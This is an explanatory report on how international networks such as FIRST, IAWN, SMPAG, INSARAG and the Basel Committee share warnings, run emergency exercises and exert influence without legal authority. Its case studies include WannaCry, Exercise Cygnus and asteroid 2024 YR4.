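Most governments have a national computer security incident response team, which receives reports of attacks and helps victims recover. Many of these teams belong to the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), founded in 1990 after separate teams had coordinated poorly in response to early self-spreading programs. Existing members must vouch for a new applicant. Personal trust matters a great deal because a team may need a foreign counterpart to help disconnect a server immediately, with no time for a diplomatic request.

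Teams mark sensitive messages with the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels that FIRST maintains. The sender chooses the label, and recipients need the sender's permission to share the information more widely than it allows. The current version, from 2022, has four colours and a stricter form of amber.

| Label | Who may receive the information | A typical use |
|---|---|---|
| RED | Only the individuals present or addressed | Describing an attack still under investigation |
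| AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know | Naming a victim's compromised accounts |
| AMBER | The same people, and clients who need it to protect themselves | Listing internet addresses that clients should block |
| GREEN | The recipient's wider professional community, but not the public | Explaining an attacker's methods to other response teams |
| CLEAR | Anyone | Publishing a security update |

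The protocol is a convention, so a team that ignores a label may face no legal penalty, but others will probably stop sending it information. The sender's control makes teams more willing to share early, before they have confirmed everything, but it can also delay a warning. If a team learns under RED that attackers are inside a hospital's network, it cannot tell the hospital until the source agrees, which is a good reason for senders to choose the least restrictive label they can accept.

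### What WannaCry showed

On 12 May 2017 a program called WannaCry began encrypting files on Windows computers around the world and demanding payment to unlock them. It spread from machine to machine without anyone opening an attachment. The National Audit Office, which scrutinises UK public spending, reported that October that the attack had affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. It had disrupted at least 34% of the 236 trusts that run hospitals and other services in England's National Health Service (NHS). Another 603 NHS organisations were infected, including 595 family doctors' practices. The NHS identified 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated that the true number was over 19,000.

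Informal contacts brought the spread of WannaCry under control within hours. Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, got a copy of the program from another researcher and noticed that it tried to contact an unregistered web address. He registered the address so that he could track infections. The address turned out to be a kill switch, because WannaCry stopped running on any computer that could reach it. Other researchers helped establish what had happened. Organisations would normally have blocked the address as a precaution, so they needed to hear quickly that they should leave it unblocked. In the EU, national response teams used their new network's joint procedures for the first time.

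None of this unlocked files that WannaCry had already encrypted. The most useful warning had come much earlier, when Microsoft released a fix for the flaw in March 2017 and NHS Digital, the health service's technology agency, sent out critical alerts in March and April. The auditors found that the health department had no formal way to check whether local organisations had acted on the alerts. NHS Digital had inspected 88 trusts before the attack and none had passed, but it could not order them to improve. The department later put the cost of the attack at £92 million.

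Communication also broke down during the attack. The department had a response plan but had not tested it with local organisations, and some of them reported the attack to the police because they didn't know whom to call. Many lost email because their systems were infected or they had switched them off, so staff used personal phones and WhatsApp. A list of trusted contacts is of little use in a cyberattack if it is stored only on the affected computers.

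For years, the response teams had also not known about the flaw that the attackers exploited. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said that the attackers had used a technique stolen from the US National Security Agency. The agency had reportedly known of the flaw for several years before it warned Microsoft. Better cooperation between response teams would not have revealed a secret that an intelligence agency wanted to keep for its own operations.

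### Conditions for sharing

Institutions share more readily when they expect something useful back. A national flu centre that sends samples abroad gets analysis it may be unable to do itself, and a response team that reports an attack may learn how another country stopped it. Indonesia complained in 2007 that the exchange of flu samples had become one-sided. A member that gets nothing it can use has little reason to keep sharing, but the return need not be equal, and usually can't be, since a small country will never produce as much data as a large one.

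Common standards make shared information more useful. Flu laboratories can compare their ferret results because they use the same reference viruses, and response teams exchange lists of malicious addresses in formats that security software can read automatically. Without such standards, a sudden increase in reports during an emergency could overwhelm the people who interpret them.

Staff also need legal permission to share information. In the EU, for example, an internet address can count as personal data, so the data protection regulation recognises network security as a legitimate reason for response teams to process such data. The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protected companies from some lawsuits when they shared signs of an attack, but the law had an expiry date, and the protection lapsed for several weeks in late 2025. A network's terms of reference cannot override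 national law, so members need to settle these legal questions before an emergency.

Fear of blame may be the hardest obstacle to remove. A company that reports a break-in risks lawsuits and bad publicity, and a country that reports a new disease risks losing trade and tourism. When South African scientists announced the Omicron variant of COVID-19 in November 2021, many countries banned travel from southern Africa within days. Confidential reporting can protect a company for a while, but it does much less for a country with a spreading outbreak, because other governments need to know where the outbreak is.

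### What to publish and what to hold back

A good public warning tells people what is at risk and how to protect themselves. A warning about a software flaw should name the affected products and explain how to install the fix, but leave out working attack code. Researchers commonly give the manufacturer time to prepare a fix before they publish anything. Even then, attackers can study the fix to locate the flaw, and WannaCry infected computers whose owners had not installed a fix released two months earlier. AI institutes have to make similar decisions about what to withhold when they publish guidance on testing dangerous capabilities.

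Flu surveillance can be fairly open because most of its findings help defenders far more than attackers. WHO publishes its antibody scores and strain choices, but a research collaboration confidentially shares some estimates of vaccine effectiveness with it.

Methods for making a virus more dangerous are harder to share. In 2011 two research groups altered H5N1 so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. A US biosecurity advisory board first asked the journals to leave out the details. Other scientists objected that surveillance laboratories needed to know which mutations to look for. Officials considered giving the full papers only to people with a legitimate need but could not find a practical way to do so. In March 2012 the board recommended publishing revised versions, and both papers appeared that year.

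The cyber teams' practice of keeping details secret until a fix is ready would not have solved this problem, because a software company can often fix a flaw within weeks, whereas a method for making a biological virus spread more easily could remain dangerous for decades. A network that handles such information would need to decide who may see it, and who may approve exceptions, before it receives any requests.

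## What do joint exercises test, and are their lessons used?

Before a real emergency, joint exercises let a network's members try out its arrangements for who may see a warning and who must answer it. They can only find out whether these arrangements work by trying them.

The cheapest kind is a discussion, or tabletop, exercise, in which participants hear about a fictional emergency and explain what they would do. It is good at exposing confusion about who does what. NASA's *PD TTX5*, the report on a 2024 US tabletop exercise about an asteroid threat, noted that some participants did not fully understand SMPAG's role. But participants don't have to carry out their plans, so an official can promise to alert every hospital within an hour without anyone testing whether she can.

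A communication drill checks a network's list of contact points, the offices that must be reachable to receive and send warnings. The organisers send these offices a test message and time their answers. The IAEA calls its version ConvEx-1. A drill takes little time, so a network can repeat it often, but it doesn't test what a government would do with a warning.

In a full-scale exercise, staff carry out their emergency jobs in something close to real time. They open crisis centres, send out teams and take measurements. It is the most realistic kind and by far the most expensive, so most networks can hold one only every few years. (AI institutes also speak of "joint testing exercises", but those test AI models, not the people who would respond to an emergency.)

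### Designing an exercise

Organisers should first choose a capability specific enough that an exercise could show participants lack it. For example, an exercise can test whether each national laboratory can tell its neighbours about a positive result within two hours on a Sunday, but "readiness for a pandemic" is too vague to test.

Exercise planners then write a scenario that requires the capability they want to test. Participants cannot practise anything that should have happened before the scenario begins, so an exercise that starts with a virus already everywhere will not show whether a country could have contained it.

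During the exercise, the organisers release new information, called injects, that requires participants to make new decisions. In a recent asteroid exercise, for example, IAWN's *Potential Asteroid Impact Notification* moved the scenario forward to April 2028, raised the chance of impact to 100% and narrowed the area at risk to a strip 470 km long across Angola and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Some injects should be late, wrong or contradictory, as reports often are in a real emergency.

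Observers record when each message arrived, who made each decision, what that person knew and how long the decision took. Without these records, organisers have to rely on participants' memories, and people tend to remember decisions better than delays.

Every weakness found in an exercise needs a correction with a named owner, a deadline and enough money. This did not happen after Exercise Alice, held in London in February 2016. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report*, the exercise simulated an outbreak of MERS, a deadly coronavirus disease, that grew from three patients to 50 confirmed cases. It produced 12 actions, but the health department never assigned them to anyone. The department did not complete some of them, including a briefing paper on South Korea's MERS outbreak and a plan comparing quarantine with self-isolation, both of which would have been useful in early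 2020.

Finally, the organisers test the same capability again. They should change the scenario so that participants can't answer from memory, but keep the conditions equally hard.

### A nuclear accident and two imaginary epidemics

ConvEx-3, the IAEA's full-scale exercise, simulated a severe accident at Romania's Cernavodă nuclear power plant on 24 and 25 June 2025. The exercise lasted 36 hours and involved more than 75 countries and 10 international organisations, according to the IAEA's *Global Nuclear Emergency Exercise Concludes, Testing International Response in Simulated Reactor Accident* (2025). The IAEA holds a ConvEx-3 exercise every three to five years to test arrangements under two conventions on nuclear emergencies.

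In the scenario, the plant released a large amount of radioactive material. Neighbouring Bulgaria and Moldova coordinated their protective measures, and teams from seven countries practised measuring radiation from the air and on the ground. The organisers also added cyber threats, problems with the plant's physical security and a social media simulator to test public information. Lithuania's nuclear regulator, VATESI, analysed events and sent information to other participants, while NEA, the OECD's nuclear agency, practised tracking decisions by governments outside Romania.

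On the day the exercise ended, the head of the IAEA's emergency centre said it had "demonstrated the strength of international cooperation". The IAEA had not yet compiled the participants' feedback, and its announcement gave no response times or error rates. The announcement is therefore good evidence that many countries took part and of what they practised, but not of how well they did. The IAEA promised a final report to guide a conference in Riyadh that December.

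WHO's Exercise Polaris tested the Global Health Emergency Corps, a framework WHO launched in 2023 for organising each country's emergency health staff and sending experts where they are needed. The exercise took place on 3 and 4 April 2025, according to IANPHI (2025), an association of national public health institutes. Participants responded to a fictional virus spreading around the world. More than 15 countries and over 20 regional agencies, networks and other partners took part, according to the Saudi Medical Journal's *WHO brings countries together to test collective pandemic response* (2025). CIDRAP's *Quick takes* counted more than 350 experts and listed countries as different as Canada, Germany, Somalia and Ukraine.

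A larger exercise, Polaris II, followed on 22 and 23 April 2026. It involved 26 countries and territories, 600 experts and more than 25 partners, according to EMPHNET's *Practicing today for tomorrow's emergencies*. In the scenario this time, the outbreak had reached 27 countries and WHO had already declared an international emergency. WHO (2026) said that Polaris II built on recommendations from the countries in the first exercise and that the two exercises were now part of a multi-year programme.

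A second exercise can show whether a country has improved only if that country also took part in the first. PAHO's *The Region of the Americas continues to strengthen its pandemic response capacity* (2026) names five participants in Polaris II: Brazil, Colombia, El Salvador, Paraguay and Suriname. Only Colombia had been on the 2025 list. Bringing in new countries gives more people practice, which may well be WHO's main aim, but it makes comparison harder. WHO could include new countries and still measure improvement by giving a few returning countries the same timed task each year.

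### An imaginary asteroid

The hypothetical asteroid exercise for the 2025 Planetary Defense Conference left a much fuller record. *Overall Results of the SMPAG Work Package on Mission Scenarios* (Cano, Barbee and colleagues, 2025) describes two stages, or "epochs". On 1 August 2024 IAWN issued a mock warning that an asteroid called 2024 PDC25 had a 1.6% chance of hitting the Earth on 24 April 2041. The asteroid was probably 90 to 160 metres across, but possibly as small as 50 or as large as 280. By early October the chance of impact had risen to 10%.

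Eleven members were represented when SMPAG met in Milan that month to settle its advice, according to SMPAG's *Summary of the 23rd Meeting of the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group* (2024). Neither China's nor Russia's agency was on the attendance list. Cano and colleagues give the main recommendations:

- start designing a spacecraft to fly quickly past the asteroid
- consider redirecting a spacecraft already in flight to take an early look
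- start designing another spacecraft to travel alongside the asteroid and study it closely
- start designing missions to deflect or break it up by crashing spacecraft into it, and to deflect it with an ion beam, in which a nearby spacecraft pushes it with engine exhaust
- simulate in detail whether an impact could break it up

This was sensible advice for a 10% risk. Early design work costs far less than building a spacecraft, and governments could stop if the danger passed. If they waited for certainty, they would need more or larger spacecraft, because a late push has less time to change an asteroid's path.

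The second stage began on 16 December 2024, when the scenario moved forward to April 2028. A spacecraft had flown past the asteroid and found that it was about 150 metres across, and an impact in central or southern Africa was now certain. Estimates of the asteroid's mass still ranged from 2 to 7 million tonnes.

SMPAG's working group on missions told the full group that decision-makers first had to choose whether to push the asteroid's path north or south. Pushing it north would require a shift of about 7,400 km, but a mission that only partly succeeded could move the impact to heavily populated parts of Africa or Europe. Pushing it south would require a shift of about 15,400 km, but the path would move mostly over sea. If they chose south, they also had to decide whether to accept a partial deflection, which might let the asteroid fall near Antarctica and damage the ice sheet or cause tsunamis.

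The remaining choice was the method. Crashing spacecraft into the asteroid could only push it south, and would take four to seven spacecraft plus one to observe. Ion beams would take two or three spacecraft to push it north and four or five to push it south. A single spacecraft carrying several nuclear devices could push it in either direction. Although the teams had analysed the nuclear option, the main recommendations from the first stage had not included starting to design such a mission. The exercise showed that postponing a politically sensitive question might leave the option that needs the fewest spacecraft the least ready.

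The scenario assumed that governments had accepted nearly all of SMPAG's first-stage advice, paid for the missions and launched the first on time. This gave the engineers realistic data for the second stage, but it meant the exercise didn't test whether governments would act on the advice, the step at which purely advisory bodies are weakest.

Members also learned from the exercise how to organise themselves better. *Summary of Ad Hoc Meeting of the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group* (2025) records that delegates praised the division into work packages, but that the German agency pointed out that some, including the one on instruments, were unfinished. Delegations had been fitting the exercise around their regular jobs. In October 2025 SMPAG agreed to keep using a shared data folder, which had made it easier to cross-check teams' results, and to involve its legal coordinator from the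 start next time. It will take part in another exercise for the May 2027 conference in Montreal, where outsiders can see whether it has made these changes.

### Do exercises improve performance?

Most claims that exercises work rely on what participants and organisers say afterwards. NASA's delegate called the asteroid exercise very valuable, and WHO's Director-General said Polaris II had shown "what is possible when we act together". Both may be right, but neither statement is a measurement. Participants can become more confident because they learned something or because the scenario was easy.

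Systematic reviews have found the same weakness in published research. *Effectiveness of hospital staff mass-casualty incident training methods* (Hsu and colleagues, 2004) found 21 studies that met its criteria. The results suggested that drills could help to train hospital staff, but most of the studies had serious flaws. *What is the value of health emergency preparedness exercises?* (Skryabina and colleagues, 2017) reviewed a wider range of health exercises. Participants often reported knowing more and feeling better prepared, but there was much less evidence that their organisations later performed better in real emergencies. Both reviews concern health services, so they provide little evidence about international networks.

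Speed and accuracy are fairly easy to measure. In a study published in 2005, the RAND researchers Dausey, Lurie and Diamond made test calls to 19 local health agencies in the United States, reporting urgent cases of disease, and timed the responses, which varied widely. The study measured how well the agencies performed, but not whether drills had made them faster.

A network could test whether regular drills improve responses to alerts by picking half its contact points at random and drilling them every three months. After a year, it could send an unannounced alert to all of them and compare how the two halves respond. This would cost very little and provide better evidence than a satisfaction survey, although with only a few dozen contact points it would detect only a large difference.

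Real emergencies provide some evidence, but it is hard to interpret. In December 2019 South Korean disease experts held a tabletop exercise about a family who had been to China and had an unknown pneumonia. Reuters later reported that the exercise had helped the country develop coronavirus tests quickly. However, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry noted that South Korea had also built up its laboratories and isolation beds after its 2015 MERS outbreak. These probably mattered more than one exercise.

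The asteroid networks faced a real case while their exercise was still running. According to SMPAG, on 29 January 2025 IAWN warned the UN that asteroid 2024 YR4 had a 1.3% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. SMPAG's members, who had been meeting weekly for six months, judged it too early for immediate action. Later observations ruled out the impact. The practice probably helped, but nobody knows how the members would have done without it.

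There is better evidence for the narrower claim that exercises find real weaknesses. They improve performance only if somebody then corrects those weaknesses. In Britain, most of these corrections were unfinished when the COVID-19 pandemic came.

### Exercise Cygnus

In October 2016 more than 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day test of Britain's plans for pandemic flu. They came from 13 government departments, the health services, the devolved nations, local emergency partnerships and six prisons. The scenario began in the seventh week of a pandemic that would infect up to half the population and cause 200,000 to 400,000 excess deaths. Participants worked through four simulated meetings of COBR, the government's crisis centre.

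The organisers drew 22 detailed lessons. Hospitals, social care and services for managing the dead could not expand enough, and organisations had planned separately. The exercise report stated that Britain's preparations were "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". Ministers discussed pandemic flu in February 2017, but the Inquiry found no reference to this conclusion in that discussion.

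The following month the government set up a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board to do the work. It was supposed to finish by early 2018, but by August 2017 a senior official was warning that the health department had not committed enough resources. From late 2018, planning for a possible no-deal exit from the European Union took priority. The board did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019, and the ministerial committee it reported to had not met since February 2017. Matt Hancock, health secretary from July 2018, told the Inquiry he had found the board's existence reassuring.

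In June 2020, three months into Britain's first lockdown, work on 14 of the 22 lessons from Cygnus was still incomplete. Former ministers argued that Brexit planning had also helped, by adding about 15,000 staff and improving knowledge of medical supply chains. The Inquiry accepted that there had been benefits, but concluded that the board would have missed its deadline anyway. It also blamed bureaucracy, high staff turnover and secrecy. Only 8 of 42 local emergency partnerships took part in Cygnus, and the Local Government Association obtained the report only in 2020, after another organisation went to court.

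Completing all 22 lessons would not have prepared Britain fully for COVID-19. Cygnus dealt only with flu and began too late in the imaginary pandemic to try out mass testing, contact tracing or other ways of stopping the spread. Still, expanding hospital and social care capacity would have helped in almost any pandemic. The Inquiry judged, plausibly, that Britain would have been "far better prepared" if it had run better exercises and acted on them.

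### The government's reply

The Inquiry recommended a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years. It wanted governments to publish a report within three months of each emergency exercise and an action plan, stating who would do what, within six months. It also called for an independent statutory body to scrutinise preparedness.

The government accepted much of this but gave itself more time. According to Civil Service World's *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report*, it said it would aim to publish exercise reports within three months, but that those on the largest exercises might take up to 12. In the Cabinet Office's *UK Government UK COVID-19 Inquiry Response* (2025), it planned a large national exercise every year from 2026 to 2030. It rejected the new statutory body. Instead, from April 2026, the UK Resilience Academy, a government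 training body, would convene expert panels with outside chairs, and the government would publish their conclusions unless security prevented it.

The panels may give excellent advice, but ministers could stop convening them, as they did with the committee that oversaw the Cygnus work. The panels therefore do not fully replace a statutory body, which only Parliament could abolish.

Exercise Pegasus was the first test of the new approach. According to Parallel Parliament (2025), a site that republishes parliamentary proceedings, it took place on 18 September, 9 October and 30 October 2025 and concerned a new enterovirus from a fictional island. Unlike Cygnus, it covered the disease's emergence and containment as well as the later response. A minister told the House of Lords that the government planned a further phase on recovery for summer 2026 and promised the full findings for that winter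 (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The Inquiry's timetable would have required a report by the end of January 2026, counting from the exercise's last day in October.

Despite the delay, the UK government used early findings from Pegasus in its *Pandemic preparedness strategy*, which replaced a 2011 flu strategy. But until the full report appears, councils, care homes and other outsiders cannot compare the problems Pegasus exposed with the corrections the government has chosen.

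### Scoring an alert drill

A network can measure its progress with a few simple figures. For example, a network with 40 national contact points could send a test alert at 2 a.m. on a Sunday and require each office to answer within 30 minutes and name the ministry it would inform. If the drill exposed 18 problems, such as outdated phone numbers and unstaffed night shifts, the network would assign an owner and a deadline to each correction. A year later it would repeat the drill at the same hour, without warning.

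| Measure | First drill | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Contact points that answered at all | 34 of 40 (85%) | 37 of 40 (93%) |
| Answered within 30 minutes | 22 of 40 (55%) | 31 of 40 (78%) |
| Median time, counting silent offices as slowest | 27 minutes | 19 minutes |
| Named the correct ministry | 30 of 40 (75%) | 33 of 40 (83%) |
| Corrections completed | None yet | 11 of 18 (61%) |

The percentages use all 40 contact points, including those that never answered. If the network counted only those that replied, 65% of the answers in the first drill would have been on time, and its results would look better the more often its slowest members failed to reply. Holding the second drill on a Tuesday morning would also make the results look better.

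A network can easily overcount completed corrections. Suppose one of the three offices that did not respond in the second drill had reported its correction as complete after updating its phone number, but still had nobody on duty at night. The network should reopen that correction and close it only when the office answers a night-time alert. It should also check which countries the three offices belong to, since a 93% response rate matters little if the emergency starts in one of those countries.

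## What authority does a body have if its advice binds no one?

A body without legal authority can issue a warning when events meet an agreed trigger, call decision-makers together, certify that an institution is competent, or publish a review of a member's performance. Each of these powers works only if somebody else then acts. For example, if a drill shows that three countries have nobody answering alerts at night, the network cannot order them to hire night staff, but it can make it more awkward for them to do nothing.

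| Power | Example | Who must act next | If they do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issuing a warning | IAWN, on asteroids | The UN's space office, which informs governments, and then the governments | The warning is on record, but nobody prepares |
| Convening decision-makers | SMPAG, on deflection missions | The governments that would pay for a mission | The options stay on paper |
| Certifying competence | INSARAG, on rescue teams | The stricken country, which chooses the teams it admits | Certified teams stay at home, or uncertified ones arrive |
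| Publishing a peer review | The Basel Committee, on bank rules | The regulator or parliament responsible for the rules | The gap remains, and investors and foreign regulators can read about it |

### Triggers for an asteroid warning

*Recommended Criteria & Thresholds for Action for Potential NEO Impact Threat* sets out the three triggers that SMPAG's members accepted in February 2017. For a trigger to apply, all the conditions in its row must hold.

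| Action | Chance of impact | Size | Time until impact | Did 2024 YR4 qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAWN warns the world | Above 1% | Above 10 metres | Any | Yes |
| Planning begins on the ground | Above 10% | Above 20 metres | Within 20 years | No, the chance peaked at 3.1% |
| SMPAG begins planning missions | Above 1% | Above 50 metres | Within 50 years | Probably, but its size was uncertain |

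The 1% threshold is a compromise between alarming people too often and warning them too late. Planning on the ground starts at a higher probability because emergency services need some idea of where the asteroid might land. Even if the calculations are sound, about 99 of every 100 asteroids with a 1% chance of impact will miss, so a network that uses this threshold should expect nearly all its first warnings to be about asteroids that miss.

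### Asteroid 2024 YR4

A NASA-funded telescope in Chile discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024, two days after it passed the Earth. Centres at NASA and ESA, and a third in Italy called NEODyS, calculate impact chances independently. They soon put the chance of an impact on 22 December 2032 at about 0.05%.

Most such figures fall within days, but this one rose. Astronomers at first know an asteroid's orbit only roughly, so its possible positions on the day of the encounter form a long strip. If the Earth covers 1% of the strip, the chance of impact is about 1%. New measurements shorten the strip, so as long as the Earth is still on it, it covers a larger share and the chance rises. If the asteroid is going to miss, later measurements leave the Earth off the strip, and the chance drops to nearly zero.

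*Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4* (Borzych, 2025) reports that by mid-January, Davide Farnocchia at NASA's centre had estimated a 70% chance that the asteroid's impact probability would pass 1%. Borzych, a US Air Force colonel on a fellowship at NASA, interviewed 36 specialists and read 900 emails for the review. NASA's planetary defence office commissioned the review and had coordinated the effort it examined, so the review is better evidence of when things happened than of how well everyone did.

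The network nearly lost one of its three centres at this stage, when wildfires in California shut down NASA's laboratory and its servers on 8 January. Farnocchia kept working from Idaho, and the two European centres were unaffected. On 27 January all three centres agreed that the chance had passed 1%.

Two days later, IAWN issued its first warning outside an exercise, putting the chance of impact at 1.3%. *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025) gave the asteroid's likely size as 40 to 90 metres. An impact could occur anywhere along a corridor from the eastern Pacific through northern South America and Africa to South Asia, with blast damage up to 50 km away. According to the notice, the chance might rise to "a couple tens of percent" but would more likely drop below 1%. UNOOSA sent the notice to all UN member states on 30 January.

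On 4 February, IAWN's Steering Committee decided that it would next write to governments if the chance of impact rose above 10%, fell below 1%, or was still above 1% when the asteroid faded from view in about April (IAWN 2025). This was a good decision, because the estimate was changing almost daily and a stream of official notices would have been confusing. The chance peaked on 18 February at 3.1% by NASA's calculation, 2.8% by ESA's and 2.3% by NEODyS's. None of these figures met the conditions for another notice, but the public could follow the estimates on the centres' websites.

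New observations then brought the chance of impact below 1% within three days. In its *Final Notification* (2025), dated 24 February, IAWN told governments that the chance was 0.004% and that the asteroid posed no significant threat for the next century.

### Three months of waiting

At a special video meeting on 31 January, SMPAG's members judged that it was too early for immediate action. They met in person on 5 February, when the chance of impact was 1.6%, and concluded that it would be "premature" to recommend particular missions, according to the group's web page, *Space Mission Planning Advisory Group*. They planned to look again by late April or early May.

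The group arguably should have started planning under its own criteria, because the chance of impact was above 1%, the possible impact was less than eight years away, and the middle of the size range was above 50 metres. Borzych describes the thresholds as guidance rather than orders. The trigger led the agencies to meet, but it could not require them to start planning.

Members thought they would lose little time by waiting until the asteroid faded, when they would have their best data before 2028. However, NASA engineers later worked out that a spacecraft sent to inspect the asteroid before its next pass in 2028 could have launched in December 2025 and arrived in February 2027. Brent Barbee, who led the analysis, said nobody can yet prepare such a mission that quickly. If it had been possible, waiting from early February to late April would have used up more than a quarter of the time before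 launch. Waiting was still reasonable when the chance of impact was 1.6%, but the lost time could have mattered if the chance had kept rising.

The case tested whether observers could share data, whether the centres could agree on a number, and whether a warning could reach every government. It did not test a decision to launch a deflection mission. SMPAG recommended no mission, so no government had to find money for one or accept the legal risk. A launch would also have raised questions for SMPAG's legal group. Under its *Terms of Reference* (2023), that group only advises SMPAG. SMPAG's plan for responding to a credible threat was still a draft in October 2025, according to its minutes.

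### A risk without a trigger

As the risk to the Earth disappeared, astronomers noticed that 2024 YR4 might hit the Moon instead. They put the chance at 3.8% in spring 2025 and raised it to 4.3% that June, after the James Webb Space Telescope measured the asteroid's position again. ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon* (2026) rounds this chance to 4%.

Webb found asteroid 2024 YR4 again on 18 and 26 February 2026, when it was far too faint for any telescope on the ground. *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (de Wit, Rivkin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new positions put its path 22,900 km from the Moon's centre, give or take 800 km, and rule out any impact on the Earth for the next 100 years. NASA announced that the Moon was safe on 5 March 2026, according to EarthSky.

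For about a year, the chance of a lunar impact was higher than the chance of an Earth impact had ever been, yet IAWN had no instructions to monitor it. A lunar impact would not have threatened people on the ground, but de Wit and colleagues note that it could have affected satellites and people working on or near the Moon. IAWN's authority to warn comes from triggers that its members agreed in advance, and the members had not considered lunar impacts.

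### How INSARAG certifies rescue teams

The International Search and Rescue Advisory Group (INSARAG) is a network of countries and rescue organisations formed in 1991, after foreign teams coordinated badly in response to the 1988 Armenian earthquake. The UN's humanitarian office, OCHA, provides its secretariat. After a big earthquake, an airport official may have to decide within minutes where to send a foreign rescue team she doesn't know, and a certificate can show her what the team can do.

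A team that wants INSARAG's classification needs its government's support. It spends a year or two preparing with a mentor from an experienced team and compiles evidence of its training, equipment and medical care. Rescuers from other countries then watch it work through a simulated earthquake for about 36 hours, from arrival at the airport to cutting people out of collapsed concrete. A light team must be able to work at one site 12 hours a day for five days. A medium team works around the clock at one site for seven days, and a heavy team does so at two sites for ten days. Each team must pass again every five years.

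The affected country can ignore the certificates. Its government decides whether to ask for help and which teams to let in, and it breaks no rule by sending an unclassified team to a building the team cannot safely enter. The certificates have more influence in a team's own country, where a fire service can use the next assessment to argue for money and training time.

### The 2023 earthquakes

On 6 February 2023, earthquakes of magnitude 7.8 and 7.6 struck near the border between Türkiye and Syria, according to the IAHE Steering Group's *Inter-Agency Humanitarian Evaluation of the Response to the Earthquakes* (2025). Türkiye asked for international help within hours. According to INSARAG's 2024 paper on its future, 199 rescue teams were in the field at the peak, with 9,739 people and 330 dogs, and 49 of the teams held INSARAG's classification. Türkiye accepted the other teams, about three-quarters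 of the total, without it.

Classification did give the response a core of teams that had practised the same methods. INSARAG's *TLs Meeting Chairmans Summary 2023* (2023) records that most teams in the network deployed and worked under its system. With shared methods, a team marks a building it has searched in a way other teams can read, so nobody searches it again by mistake.

There is much less evidence that classified teams saved more lives. Another INSARAG report lists about 5,000 rescuers in 90 teams, who saved 300 people. These numbers are much lower than the peak figures, possibly because INSARAG counted different groups of teams. The total of 300 does not show whether classified teams found more survivors than the others. Recording each team's arrival time, sites and live rescues would allow that comparison after the next earthquake, although the best teams may be given the hardest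 buildings, which would skew the results.

Most earthquake survivors get out in the first day or so with the help of neighbours and local crews, before foreign teams are ready to work. Even excellent foreign teams could therefore have prevented only a small share of the more than 50,000 deaths in Türkiye.

Syria received far less help of this kind. *Analysis of Disparities in the Initial Health Care Response*, a comparison of the two countries, reports 219 search and rescue teams in Türkiye and six in Syria. Where the shaking was strongest, 9.3 of every 1,000 people died in Syria, compared with 7.7 in Türkiye. The shortage of rescuers was probably only one reason for the difference, since years of war had also weakened Syria's buildings and hospitals.

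People in north-west Syria, outside government control, were the worst served. The UN Security Council had authorised aid deliveries through only one border crossing, and INSARAG, which could certify that a team was ready, had no power to open a border. The first UN convoy after the earthquakes arrived on 9 February. The IAHE Steering Group found that local people and organisations were the first responders there because aid agencies took a few days to mobilise and gain access. On 12 February Martin Griffiths, the UN's humanitarian chief, publicly admitted that the UN had failed the people of the north-west.

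The deployment also strained the certification system. The INSARAG (2023) steering group heard that more teams were due for reclassification than the network could easily handle, and that some teams back from the earthquakes wanted to postpone theirs. The assessors are also rescuers, so a disaster that keeps teams busy leaves fewer people to assess them. Postponement is fair to exhausted teams, but a certificate past its five-year term is weaker evidence of what a team can do.

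### How bank standards become law

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's decisions have no legal force under its charter, but its standards shape the rules for banks in most of the world. Its members are 45 central banks and bank supervisors. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which the G20 governments created in 2009 after the financial crisis, also includes finance ministries. It coordinates work on the financial system as a whole and checks whether members do what they have agreed. Its charter does not create legal obligations either, but members commit to regular peer reviews.

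Basel III is the set of standards the Committee agreed after the crisis. It covers how much capital banks must have to absorb losses and how much cash, or assets they can sell quickly, they need in case depositors withdraw their money. Each member writes the standards into national rules through its usual procedures, which may include a public consultation or a vote in parliament. A team from other member countries then compares the national rules with the standards, clause by clause, and estimates how much each difference matters for the country's banks. The Committee publishes a grade on a four-step scale from compliant to non-compliant.

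Countries often correct their rules before the grade appears, as Switzerland and Singapore did during their reviews in 2013. But in December 2014 the Committee graded the European Union's capital rules "materially non-compliant", the second-lowest grade, partly because EU law exempted many banks' derivatives trades with companies, pension funds and governments from a capital charge. The EU kept the exemption, including when it revised the law in 2024. Publishing a bad grade can shame a regulator into fixing an oversight, but it has much less effect on a choice that a parliament made deliberately.

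Even so, the earlier standards were widely adopted. By autumn 2018, all 27 jurisdictions that the Committee monitored had the main capital rules and the short-term liquidity rule in force, and 26 had rules for an extra layer of capital that regulators can raise in a boom. But a standard requiring stable funding for long-term loans, due in January 2018, did not take effect in the EU until June 2021 or in the United States until July 2021.

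The final part of Basel III has taken longer still. The Committee agreed in December 2017 that it would take effect in January 2022, then postponed it by a year because of COVID-19. Australia and Canada began applying most of it in 2023, China in January 2024 and the EU in January 2025, although the EU put off the section on trading risks until 2027. US regulators proposed their version in July 2023, but banks fiercely opposed it, and the regulators had not adopted final rules by the end of 2025. Britain moved its start to January 2027, saying it wanted to see what the United States would do. A single large member can therefore delay others without breaking any legally enforceable commitment.

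### Markets and domestic law

Investors help enforce the Basel standards. Once they knew the future Basel III minimums, they began comparing banks against them and saw any that fell short as risky to lend to. By mid-2015, all the large international banks in the Basel Committee's monitoring sample met the 7% target for the best-quality capital, though the target was not due in full until 2019. Foreign regulators also apply pressure. For example, a 1991 US law generally requires the Federal Reserve to consider whether a foreign bank's home authorities supervise it properly before letting it open a branch.

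A Basel standard does not legally bind states or banks by itself, but it becomes binding on a country's banks once that country adopts it in domestic law. The supervisor can then restrict the dividends of a bank that breaks the rules, fine the bank or close it.

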